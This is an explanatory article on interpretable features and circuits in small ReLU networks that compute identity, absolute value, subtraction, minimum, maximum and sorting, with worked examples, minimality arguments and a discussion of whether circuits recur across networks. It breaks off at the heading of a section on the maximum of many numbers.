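# Reusable features and circuits in ReLU networks that compute mathematical functions

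## ReLU networks, features, circuits and the claim that they recur

A ReLU network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one small unit, the neuron. Engineers usually set the numbers inside it by training, in which a program adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network usually works, but the training procedure does not explain how it gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain this by examining a network's internal quantities. Much of the field assumes that networks consist of parts a person can understand one at a time, and some of it also assumes that the same parts occur in different networks. Networks for elementary mathematical functions, such as the absolute value of a number or the smaller of two numbers, are convenient for testing both assumptions because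 each part has an exact formula.

### Neurons, layers and kinks

A neuron takes one or more numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the products, and adds another fixed number (the bias). It then applies an activation function to the total. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −2 and bias 1 computes ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 1). The neuron is on when the total is positive and off otherwise.

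Neurons that take the same inputs side by side form a layer. A layer is hidden if its outputs go to further neurons or to a final sum, and do not themselves leave the network. The weights in the final sum are the readout weights, and no ReLU follows it. A network with one hidden layer computes

y = V · ReLU(Wx + b) + c,

where each row of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron, b holds the biases, each column of V holds the readout weights of one neuron, and c is an optional constant. Deeper networks pass the output of one hidden layer through another before the final sum.

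Two neurons are enough to show how this behaves. Let the input be a single number x, and let

h1 = ReLU(x − 1), h2 = ReLU(2x − 6), y = 3·h1 − 2·h2.

| x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Below x = 1 both neurons are off and y = 0. Between 1 and 3 only the first is on, and y = 3x − 3. Above 3 both are on, and y = 3(x − 1) − 2(2x − 6) = 9 − x. The slope goes from 0 to 3 to −1, changing only at kinks, the points where a neuron switches between off and on. Here the kinks are at x = 1 and x = 3. From left to right, the slope changes at a kink by the neuron's readout weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight, which is 3 × 1 = 3 at the first kink and −2 × 2 = −4 at the second. With two inputs, the kink of a first-layer neuron is a straight line in the plane, such as x1 − 2x2 + 1 = 0, and with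 more inputs it is a hyperplane.

The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, each ReLU either passes its total along unchanged or returns zero, so the network reduces to a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to one weighted sum plus a constant. N hidden neurons allow at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the network's graph consists of finitely many flat pieces, which join up because ReLU has no jumps. Such functions are called piecewise linear. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reaches the same result by starting with single neurons. Each ReLU neuron is piecewise linear with two regions, and a network only adds and composes such functions.

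In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved the converse, that a ReLU network with at most ⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers can represent any piecewise linear function of n inputs exactly. One hidden layer is enough for one input, and two are enough for two or three inputs. Their proof rewrites the function as a sum of maxima, each with a plus or minus sign and each over at most n + 1 weighted sums. It then computes every maximum by comparing numbers in pairs, so it reuses one small part, the maximum of two numbers, throughout the network.

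For a single input there is an explicit recipe. Let the slopes of the pieces be m1, ..., mn from left to right, let the kinks lie at x2, ..., xn, and let (x1, y1) be a point on the first piece. Then, in the form that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses,

f(x) = y1 + m1(x − x1) + Σ (m_k − m_(k−1)) · ReLU(x − x_k), with k running from 2 to n.

Each kink gets one ReLU, whose coefficient is the change in slope at that kink. In the example, the slopes are 0, 3 and −1, so the function is 3·ReLU(x − 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 3). The weights differ from those above, but the function is the same because ReLU(2x − 6) equals 2·ReLU(x − 3). The same computation can therefore be written with different weights, which makes it harder to recognise a circuit in a weight matrix.

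Arora and colleagues also showed that, in this one-input case, a network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 neurons to compute a function with p pieces, because each neuron adds at most one kink, and that p neurons are enough. The example has three pieces and uses two neurons, the minimum. Some functions need the extra neuron because one neuron per kink cannot match the slopes of their outer pieces. A second neuron at one of the kinks, facing the other way, then supplies the missing slope. The p-neuron bound requires at least two pieces and a constant added at the output. A sloping straight line such as f(x) = x has only one piece but takes two neurons, because the output of a single ReLU neuron either bends or stays flat.

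Squares and products are curved, so a ReLU network can approximate them to any accuracy over a bounded range but cannot compute them exactly.

### The three claims about image models

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from research on much larger networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims after long study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay presents all three as speculative and compares them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the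 last of which proved badly wrong.

Their best-known feature is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved boundaries in one orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence for it. They searched for images that maximise the neuron's activity and got curves, they tested it on synthetic curves, and they found that neurons in later layers use it to build circles and spirals. They also read a method of curve detection off the weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the same series, describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand to follow that method. Its curve neurons responded to test curves much as those in the trained network do.

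There was less evidence for universality. Curve detectors, and neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, appeared in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They said a proper test would look for the same features over several layers of several models, with the same weight structure between them. A high correlation between two neurons would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly but detect different things.

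Later work has done more to widen the search for matching neurons than to meet this test. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) reports neurons that share a concept, such as object contours or colours, across eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of neurons shared between families of language models, in models as large as Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B. These findings are about features, and two networks with matching neurons could still compute or use them through different weights.

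### Features and circuits when the inputs are numbers

In a network whose inputs are plain numbers, both terms can have stricter definitions. A feature is a quantity computed from the input by one hidden neuron or by a fixed linear combination of hidden neurons. A circuit is a set of neurons, together with the weights into, between and out of them, that computes a stated function. In the example above, h1 is a feature that equals the amount by which x exceeds 1, or zero if it does not, and the combination 3·h1 − 2·h2 is also a feature. The two neurons, with their incoming weights 1 and 2, biases −1 and −6, and readout weights 3 and −2, are a circuit for the function with slopes 0, 3 and −1.

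We can prove claims about these networks with algebra, without interpreting pictures. For example, h1 equals the amount by which x exceeds 1, for every x. By contrast, the claim that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects curves is a hypothesis that some rare image could refute. Current researchers have good reason to use looser definitions for large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties a feature to a concept and requires that the feature's activity predict the concept and causally affect its expression in the model. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose components jointly contribute to a behaviour. In a network of a few neurons, we can work out prediction and causal effect from the formulas, without separate experiments.

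The survey also explains why single neurons in a ReLU layer deserve attention. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the computation singles out. Replacing h1 and h2 with two mixtures of them before applying ReLU would generally change what the network computes. After the ReLU, however, the next step receives only weighted sums of neurons, which is why the definition of a feature also allows combinations of neurons.

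Two complications remain even with numbers. A neuron in the second hidden layer or later has a formula with several cases, because its inputs are piecewise linear, and a short name may fit only some of those cases. Trained weights are also rarely round numbers. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(0.98x1 − 1.03x2 + 0.01) is close to the difference detector ReLU(x1 − x2), which gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2. Whether the neuron counts as a difference detector depends on a tolerance that the researcher has to choose and state.

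### Recurrence and sharing

"Reuse" can mean either recurrence or sharing. Recurrence is when the same feature or circuit appears in separately built or separately trained networks. Sharing is when a single network uses the same set of neurons for several functions. If the example network had a second output, z = 5 − h1, it would use the neuron h1 for both y and z, which is sharing. If a new network trained only to compute z also developed ReLU(x − 1), that would be recurrence. Either can happen without the other, since a hundred networks might all contain the same neuron and each use it for only one function, while one network might use a neuron found in no other network for several functions.

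Studies of language models report examples of both recurrence, where the same circuit appears in different models, and sharing, where one model uses part of a circuit for different tasks. One study traced a model's circuit for *indirect object identification*, the task of naming the recipient in a sentence about giving. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reported the same circuit in a second model, GPT2-Medium, and found that part of it plays the same role there in a different task. Olah and colleagues' universality claim concerns recurrence.

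The definition of "the same circuit" matters as much. Barez and colleagues separate weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge too. They find that recurring features and circuits support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, because the evidence usually rests on similarity measures whose results have proved fragile. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) similarly observes that results for and against universality across the literature seem to conflict partly because they differ drastically in scope and in what they treat as equivalent. Even for a task as small as modular addition, researchers have disagreed over whether networks trained on identical data form unrelated circuits, as *On the geometry and topology of representations*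 (2025) recounts.

The two-neuron example shows how far apart the standards can lie. Consider a second network, this time with two hidden layers:

g(x) = ReLU(6 − 3·ReLU(3 − x) − ReLU(x − 3)).

For every x up to 9, g gives the same output as the first network. For example, both return 3 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 5. Internally they have little in common, since both first-layer neurons of g have their kink at 3 and the bend at x = 1 arises only in the second layer. Above 9 the outputs differ, because g stays at zero while the first network goes negative. Someone who tested both only on inputs between 0 and 9 would see identical outputs and could wrongly infer that the networks use the same circuit. By contrast, the version with 4·ReLU(x − 3) in place of 2·ReLU(2x − 6) differs from the original only in how its weights are scaled, so it is reasonable to call that the same circuit.

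### Osier's project

In 2022, in a final project for a Columbia reading group on AI safety, Sean Osier investigated whether the three claims about image networks, that features exist, that circuits exist and that both recur, also hold for networks that compute basic mathematical functions. He derived by hand what he called the optimal architecture and weights for each function, looked for pieces that came up repeatedly, and then checked the results in code. In the mathematical literature, *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) takes a closely related approach. It treats a network as an algorithm that one programs instead of training, and uses sorting as an example.

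Osier lists "positiveness" and "negativeness" detectors, called sign detectors here, and "greaterness" detectors, the difference detectors mentioned above. He also lists identity circuits, which return their input unchanged; negative identity circuits, which flip its sign; and subtraction circuits. His main claim is that the optimal network for computing the minimum of two arbitrary numbers consists wholly of features and circuits that already occur in networks for simpler functions.

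The strength of this claim depends on how specifically a shared part is defined. Every network with one hidden layer is a sum of ReLU neurons, so in the weakest sense they all consist of the same part. Osier's version is stronger because it concerns neurons with particular weights. It could have been false, since the minimum might have required a neuron that no simpler function on his list needs. However, the functions are closely related. Finding the smaller of two numbers depends on the sign of their difference, so it is less surprising that the minimum network overlaps with the subtraction network than that a curve detector forms in four differently designed image models.

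Deriving networks by hand also has a limit. Someone who has just worked out an identity circuit will tend to use it again, and the finished network then shows only that its parts are sufficient. Showing that they are necessary requires either a proof that no equally small network can do without them or evidence from networks that nobody designed. In his written summary, Osier gives no criterion for "optimal" and reports no network widths, losses or success rates, leaving the details to slides, a video and the project's code. He says that the theoretical results hold in practice, but his plans for further work included training methods that would "more reliably produce optimal, interpretable models", which suggests that ordinary training did not always produce the networks he had derived.

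## Sign detectors, identity, absolute value and subtraction

The smallest useful parts of a ReLU network take a single number x. The same two neurons are enough to compute x, −x or |x|. Subtraction takes two numbers, and at least two quite different circuits can compute it.

### Two neurons, three functions

The sign detectors are the neurons p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x), with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and biases of 0. Both have a kink at x = 0, where they output zero. For any other input, exactly one neuron is on, p if x is positive and n if x is negative, and its value is |x|. At x = 5, p is 5 and n is 0. At x = −3, p is 0 and n is 3.

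Subtracting n = ReLU(−x) from p = ReLU(x) gives the identity circuit, x = p − n. If x is positive, n is zero and p equals x. If x is negative, p is zero and n equals −x, so p − n is again x. For example, at x = −3, p − n = 0 − 3 = −3. The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) lists the circuit's seven parameters as 1, −1 (incoming weights), 0, 0 (biases), 1, −1 (readout weights) and 0 (output constant). Reversing the signs of the readout weights gives negation, −x = n − p. Setting both readout weights to 1 gives the absolute value, |x| = p + n.

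| Function | Weight into p | Weight into n | Readout of p | Readout of n | Output at x = −3 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 5 |
| Negation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Absolute value | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The incoming weights are the same in every row, so the three circuits have the same two hidden features and differ only in how they combine them. A network with three outputs can therefore compute all three functions with two hidden neurons, instead of the six that three separate networks would use.

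Other readout weights give other functions. The output a·p + b·n has slope a to the right of zero and slope −b to the left, so the pair can compute any function made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin. With a = 1 and b = −1/2, for example, it computes the larger of x and x/2, which is −1.5 at x = −3. The values of p and n can also be recovered from x and |x|. *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (2021), which develops a diagram notation for piecewise linear functions, defines ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2, and similarly ReLU(−x) is (|x| − x)/2. The two pairs therefore carry the same information. Looking for features requires some caution because a feature may be a linear combination of neurons. A network trained only to return x will also contain |x| as a feature if it uses the sign detectors, even if nothing in the network uses |x|.

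These derivations show that two neurons are sufficient. For the absolute value, these particular neurons are also necessary, at least with one hidden layer and inputs from the whole real line. The graph of |x| bends at zero, so some neuron must have its kink there. That neuron is flat on one side, but |x| is flat on neither, so the network needs a second neuron. If the second neuron had its kink elsewhere, the output would bend there too. Both kinks are therefore at zero, and the neurons must face opposite ways, since two that face the same way add up to a multiple of a single neuron. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) classifies the smallest one-hidden-layer networks for any function that such networks can compute. Its theorem also implies that |x| needs two neurons, and that they are unique except for their order and for rescaling (multiplying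 a neuron's incoming weight by a positive number and dividing its readout weight by the same number).

The identity function also takes two neurons that face opposite ways and share a kink, but the kink can be anywhere, as long as a constant added at the output compensates for the shift.

### Carrying a number through several layers

The identity circuit is useful in deep networks, where a late layer may use a number from an early one and every layer in between applies ReLU. In a network with one hidden layer, a direct connection from input to output would do the same job. Huybrechs uses the circuit in his networks for exponential and trigonometric functions. The first half of each network computes L intermediate values that the second half uses again. Carrying each value forward takes two neurons per layer, so the width is about 2L.

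*Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that a ReLU network of any depth can compute the identity with two neurons per input number in each hidden layer. The first layer splits x into p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x). Each later hidden layer copies p and n with weight 1, which works because ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, and the readout computes p − n. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* gives a version with two hidden layers in which the second layer recombines p and n into x and splits it again, so its neurons have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At x = −3, the first layer gives (0, 3) in both versions. The second layer's totals before ReLU are (0, 3) when copying and (−3, 3) when recombining, and ReLU turns both into (0, 3). The hidden neurons have the same values in both networks for every input, but the copying network has two nonzero weights between its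 hidden layers and the recombining network has four. Comparing only neuron activity would therefore make the networks look identical, although they are different circuits under a definition that includes the weights.

The identity circuit also saves weights when one network feeds another. Suppose network A adds up 100 neurons to produce one number, and network B passes that number to 100 neurons of its own. Joining them directly means multiplying the two sets of weights, which connects each of A's neurons to each of B's and takes 10,000 weights. An identity circuit in between needs only 200 weights into the pair and 200 out, but it adds one layer.

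Some architectures, such as the transformers behind current language models, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Keeping x therefore takes no neurons. Computing |x| takes one neuron, because |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). Replacing x with 0 takes two, because the layer has to compute −x to cancel the copy that the skip connection adds. *The Transformer Cookbook* includes a general recipe for such cancellation. In these networks, one would therefore expect to find the negation circuit where a plain ReLU network has the identity circuit.

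The identity circuit also works with some other activation functions. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* proves that the same seven parameters compute x exactly with softplus, ln(1 + e^t), a smooth approximation of ReLU. At x = −3 the two neurons give about 0.049 and 3.049, and their difference is −3. The absolute value circuit is not exact with softplus, because the sum of the two neurons is about 3.097 at x = −3 instead of 3, and about 1.386 at x = 0 instead of 0.

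### How the input range changes the circuit

A single ReLU neuron cannot represent x over the whole real line, because its output is constant on one side of its kink. For example, ReLU(x) is 0 at both x = −3 and x = −7, so no later step can recover which one was the input. A deep network also loses information about x if any hidden layer has only one neuron and no connection skips that layer. That neuron's output is a piecewise linear function of x that is never negative. To give different inputs different values, it would have to rise everywhere or fall everywhere, but then one of its outer pieces would be a sloping line that eventually drops below zero.

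This argument depends on x having no limits. If x is at least −c, then x + c is never negative and ReLU leaves it alone, so

x = ReLU(x + c) − c for x ≥ −c.

With c = 5, the circuit ReLU(x + c) − c correctly turns x = −3 into ReLU(2) − 5 = −3. But x = −7 gives ReLU(−2) − 5 = −5, which is wrong, and the circuit returns −5 for every input below −5. If x has an upper limit c instead, c − ReLU(c − x) works. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) applies the same method to any neuron in a network with bounded inputs. It raises the neuron's bias until the ReLU's input is never negative, then subtracts the shift in the neurons that receive the output. Chosen neurons can then be treated in the proofs as if they had no ReLU.

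The smallest identity circuit therefore has two neurons if x can be any number and one neuron if x has a limit on either side. This matters for trained networks because every finite training set has a smallest and a largest input. A network trained on numbers between −10 and 10 can fit the identity function perfectly with the single neuron ReLU(x + 10), and it then contains neither sign detector. This is the smallest circuit that works for its training inputs, and it differs from the two-neuron circuit only on inputs below −10, such as −20.

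A limited range also weakens the uniqueness result for the absolute value. If the range extends to both sides of zero, one neuron is still too few, but the two neurons no longer have to be the sign detectors. The 2018 paper just mentioned also uses the formula |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. If we substitute the one-neuron identity circuit for x, we get

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + c) + c for x ≥ −c.

If c = 5, then x = −3 gives 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 and x = 4 gives 8 − 9 + 5 = 4. This circuit is as small as p + n but does not contain ReLU(−x). It is consistent with Dereich and Kassing's theorem, which concerns functions on the whole real line, but it shows that the theorem alone is not enough to predict what a network will learn from a bounded set of examples.

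### Two circuits for subtraction

A single weighted sum computes x1 − x2 with weights 1 and −1, so subtraction needs a circuit only when the difference has to pass through a ReLU layer. One design carries x1 and x2 through separately, with an identity circuit for each, and subtracts at the readout:

x1 − x2 = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

The alternative is to subtract before the ReLU and carry only the difference:

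x1 − x2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Circuit | Neuron | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Readout weight | Value at x1 = −3, x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons | ReLU(x1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | ReLU(−x1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| | ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| | ReLU(−x2) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two neurons | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| | ReLU(x2 − x1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

The four-neuron circuit gives 0 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −5 and the two-neuron circuit gives 0 − 5 = −5. Both are correct for all inputs, but they share no neurons.

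The two-neuron circuit consists of difference detectors, one for the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 and one for the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. If we write t for x1 − x2, the two neurons are the sign detectors of t, so everything in the first table applies to them. Readout weights −1 and 1 give x2 − x1, and weights 1 and 1 give the distance |x1 − x2|. Circuits for the minimum and the maximum are also built mainly from difference detectors.

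The two subtraction circuits give the same outputs, so one has to look at a network's weights or the activity of its hidden neurons to tell which circuit it uses. The sign detectors have kinks along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and the difference detectors have kinks along the diagonal x1 = x2. In both circuits the kinks cancel, so the output is a plane.

A network with only two hidden neurons, however, must compute x1 − x2 with difference detectors, up to scale and a possible shift of their shared kink. Dereich and Kassing show that a one-hidden-layer network needs exactly two neurons to compute a non-constant linear function. The two neurons must be active on opposite sides of a shared kink, and their incoming weights must be proportional to the function's coefficients, which are 1 and −1 for x1 − x2. A network with more neurons doesn't have this constraint. As before, one neuron is enough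 if the inputs are bounded. If both lie between 0 and 10, the neuron can compute ReLU(x1 − x2 + 10), and the output subtracts 10.

Which circuit uses fewer neurons overall also depends on what else the network computes. Different readout weights on the four sign detectors produce x1, x2, x1 + x2, |x1| and |x2| as well as x1 − x2, with no further neurons. The two difference detectors can produce only functions of x1 − x2, but these include |x1 − x2|, which the four sign detectors cannot produce. Any weighted sum of the sign detectors is a function of x1 plus a function of x2, so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For |x1 − x2| these sums are 0 and 2. Either circuit can therefore be called "optimal" only for a stated input range and list of outputs.

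### Detectors give amounts

A difference detector outputs how much larger x1 is than x2, rather than the yes or no that the word "detector" suggests. It outputs 0 when x1 is less than or equal to x2. If x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, it outputs 3. If x1 = 2.001 and x2 = 2, it outputs 0.001, which may be too small to affect anything downstream, even though x1 is larger.

Huybrechs reads the ReLU neuron as a conditional statement in a program: if x ≥ 0, return x, and otherwise return 0. He shows how to build many other if-then-else statements from such neurons, provided the two branches agree wherever the condition switches. They must agree there because the output of a ReLU network is always continuous. In the ReLU statement, both branches return 0 at x = 0, so it also makes no difference whether the condition is x ≥ 0 or x > 0. The Heaviside step, "if x ≥ 0, return 1, and otherwise return 0", jumps at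 zero, so no ReLU network of any size can compute it over the real line.

The usual substitute is a steep ramp,

ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1),

which is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope k, and stays at 1 from x = 1/k onwards.

| x | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising k narrows the interval in which the answer is wrong, but it never removes that interval or reduces the largest error. A continuous function takes almost the same value just below and just above zero, while the step jumps from 0 to 1, so the function must be off by about 1/2 or more on at least one side. *The Transformer Cookbook* lists addition, subtraction, minimum and maximum as exact in a ReLU layer, but tests such as "x > 0" as approximate. *De Rham compatible Deep Neural Network FEM* (2022), a paper on numerical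 methods for differential equations, gets exact yes-or-no functions by adding neurons that apply the step itself.

The limit disappears if the inputs leave a gap. For whole numbers, the ramp with k = 1 is exact, because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1. *The Transformer Cookbook* makes a related point about representing true and false in a network. No ReLU layer can compute "not" if positive numbers mean true and all others mean false, because the output would have to jump as the input passes zero, but ReLU(1 − t) computes it exactly if 0 means false and any number from 1 upwards means true. The difference detector's output fits this second scheme when its inputs are whole numbers, because x1 then exceeds x2 by at least 1 or not at all.

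An exact 0 or 1 can in turn switch an identity circuit on and off. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformers, uses the circuit

ReLU(x − M(1 − a)) − ReLU(−x − M(1 − a)),

where a is 0 or 1 and M is larger than any possible size of x. If a = 1, the M terms vanish and the circuit returns x. If a = 0, they push both totals below zero and the circuit returns 0. With M = 100 and x = −3, the results are 0 − 3 = −3 and 0 − 0 = 0. The circuit thus multiplies x by a exactly, although a ReLU network cannot multiply two arbitrary numbers exactly. It depends on a being a true 0 or 1. If a ramp supplies a = 0.5, the totals are −53 and −47, and the circuit returns 0 instead of −1.5.

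## Minimum, maximum and sorting

A ReLU network can find the smaller of two numbers by starting from one of them and subtracting a correction. If x2 is the smaller number, it is already the answer. If x2 is larger than x1, the answer is x2 minus the amount by which it exceeds x1, and a difference detector computes exactly this amount. Since x2 has to pass through the same ReLU layer, it travels through an identity circuit:

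min(x1, x2) = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Neuron | Part | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Readout weight | Value at (5, 2) | Value at (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x2) | Identity circuit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| ReLU(−x2) | Identity circuit | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | Difference detector | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

At (5, 2) the difference detector outputs 0, so the final output is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. At (2, 5) the final output is 5 − 0 − 3 = 2. The circuit also works for negative numbers. At (−3, −7) the final output is 0 − 7 − 0 = −7.

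The roles of the two inputs can also be swapped. The mirror version carries x1 and subtracts the amount by which x1 exceeds x2:

min(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At (5, 2) it gives 5 − 0 − 3 = 2. The two versions give the same output for every input but share no neurons.

The formula for the minimum subtracts a ReLU term, and the formula for the maximum adds one: max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Huybrechs derives this from the conditional statement "if x1 ≥ x2, return x1, and otherwise return x2". Subtracting x2 from both branches gives "if x1 − x2 ≥ 0, return x1 − x2, and otherwise return 0", which a single ReLU neuron computes, and adding x2 back gives the maximum. If a skip connection delivers x2 to the output, the network needs only that one neuron. Since min(x1, x2) = −max(−x1, −x2), results about the maximum also hold for the minimum.

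A fourth neuron allows a circuit that treats both inputs alike. The smaller of two numbers lies half their distance below their midpoint:

min(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 − |x1 − x2|/2.

Here an identity circuit contributes half the sum of the inputs, using ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(−x1 − x2) with readout weights 1/2 and −1/2. The two difference detectors, each with readout weight −1/2, subtract half the distance between the inputs, so the output is the minimum. At (5, 2) the result is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. Changing the readout weights of the difference detectors to 1/2 gives the maximum. This circuit has one more neuron than the others, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours it.

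### Why two neurons are not enough

If Osier's "optimal" means the fewest neurons in one hidden layer, for inputs from the whole plane, then three is correct, and a short argument about kinks proves it.

The argument relies on Safran's (2026) proof, in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, that the kinks of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network always form complete lines (hyperplanes if there are more than two inputs), with at most one line per neuron. A neuron's line can be missing from the output only if other neurons with the same line cancel its change in slope. We can ignore neurons whose readout weight is zero or whose incoming weights are all zero, because they add at most a constant.

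The minimum bends only along the line x1 = x2. Some neuron must therefore have its kink on this line, which means that it computes a multiple of ReLU(x1 − x2) or ReLU(x2 − x1). Such neurons are not enough, because any sum of them depends only on x1 − x2 and so has the same value at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the minimum is 0 and 1. The network thus needs a neuron with its kink on another line, and a further neuron to cancel that kink, since the minimum does not bend there. It therefore needs at least three neurons, which is how many the circuit in the table has.

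The same reasoning determines the three neurons. Two of them cancel each other's kink. If both faced the same way, they would add up to zero and leave only a function of x1 − x2. They must therefore face opposite ways and add up to a sloping plane, forming an identity circuit for some weighted sum of the inputs. The remaining neuron produces the minimum's kink. If it is −ReLU(x2 − x1), the plane has to be x2, and if it is −ReLU(x1 − x2), the plane has to be x1. The two circuits given above are therefore the only ones with three neurons, apart from reordering or rescaling the neurons, or shifting the identity circuit's kink and adjusting the output constant to compensate.

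This strengthens Osier's main claim. The smallest networks with one hidden layer that compute the minimum correctly for all inputs must consist of parts from simpler networks.

Relaxing these conditions can change the identity circuit. If both inputs are nonnegative, ReLU(x2) equals x2, so the identity circuit needs only one neuron, as it does when a network only has to carry a bounded number. Two neurons are then enough to compute the minimum: min(x1, x2) = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1). With extra neurons, the network can carry x1 + x2 instead of either input. The difference detector remains in every case because any one-hidden-layer network that computes the minimum exactly, on a range that includes part of the line x1 = x2, must have a neuron with its kink on that line.

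### The comparator and the sorting network

Two separate three-neuron circuits would compute the minimum and the maximum with six neurons. Huybrechs needs only four, because both formulas can carry the same number:

min(x1, x2) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The resulting circuit is a comparator. It takes two numbers and outputs V · ReLU(W · (x1, x2)), with the minimum first and the maximum second, and it has no biases:

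```
W = [  1  -1 ]        V = [ 0  -1   1  -1 ]
    [ -1   1 ]            [ 1   0   1  -1 ]
    [  0   1 ]
    [  0  -1 ]
```

The rows of W are the two difference detectors and the two sign detectors of x2. For the input (5, 2), the hidden neurons have the values 3, 0, 2 and 0, and the outputs are 2 and 3 + 2 = 5. For (2, 5), the values are 0, 3, 5 and 0, and the outputs are 5 − 3 = 2 and 5. Both outputs use the sign detectors, so the comparator is a small example of sharing.

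Four neurons are also the fewest possible in one hidden layer. A network with three would have to consist of one of the two minimum circuits. In the circuit that carries x2, every neuron depends only on x2 when x1 is larger, so the network cannot output the maximum, x1. The circuit that carries x1 fails in the same way when x2 is larger.

A comparator puts two numbers in order, and enough comparators can sort a list. Most sorting programs choose their next comparison according to the results of earlier ones. Huybrechs uses bitonic sort instead, a method that Kenneth Batcher designed for hardware, because it makes the same comparisons for every list. The wiring can therefore be part of the weights. For four numbers it takes three steps:

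| Step | Comparisons | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5, 2, 1, 7 |
| 1 | Positions 1 and 2 ascending, 3 and 4 descending | 2, 5, 7, 1 |
| 2 | Positions 1 and 3 ascending, 2 and 4 ascending | 2, 1, 7, 5 |
| 3 | Positions 1 and 2 ascending, 3 and 4 ascending | 1, 2, 5, 7 |

A descending comparison uses the same four neurons, with the two rows of V exchanged.

For a list of N = 2^L numbers, the method takes L(L + 1)/2 steps, each with N/2 comparators working in parallel. Each step becomes one hidden layer of 2N neurons. Huybrechs's largest network sorts 16,384 numbers (L = 14), using 860,160 comparators in 105 hidden layers of 32,768 neurons each. It has 112 billion parameters, but only 15.4 million of them are nonzero. On an old desktop processor, building the network took under eight minutes and sorting a list with it took 30 milliseconds. Huybrechs says that ordinary sorting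 programs are much faster, but he wanted a deep network that sorts exactly and that a person can understand completely. Earlier neural sorting methods used smoothed versions of the minimum and maximum, which are easier to train but sort only approximately.

Even here, W and V do not appear separately between the layers, because the weights that connect one step to the next are the product of V from the earlier comparators and W from the later ones. Each later comparator takes its two inputs from two different earlier comparators, and each input is a sum of three neurons with weights 1 or −1. A difference detector beyond the first layer therefore has six nonzero incoming weights instead of two, and a whole comparator has 18. A search of the weights for rows of the form (1, −1) would find comparators only in the first layer.

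### The maximum of many numbers

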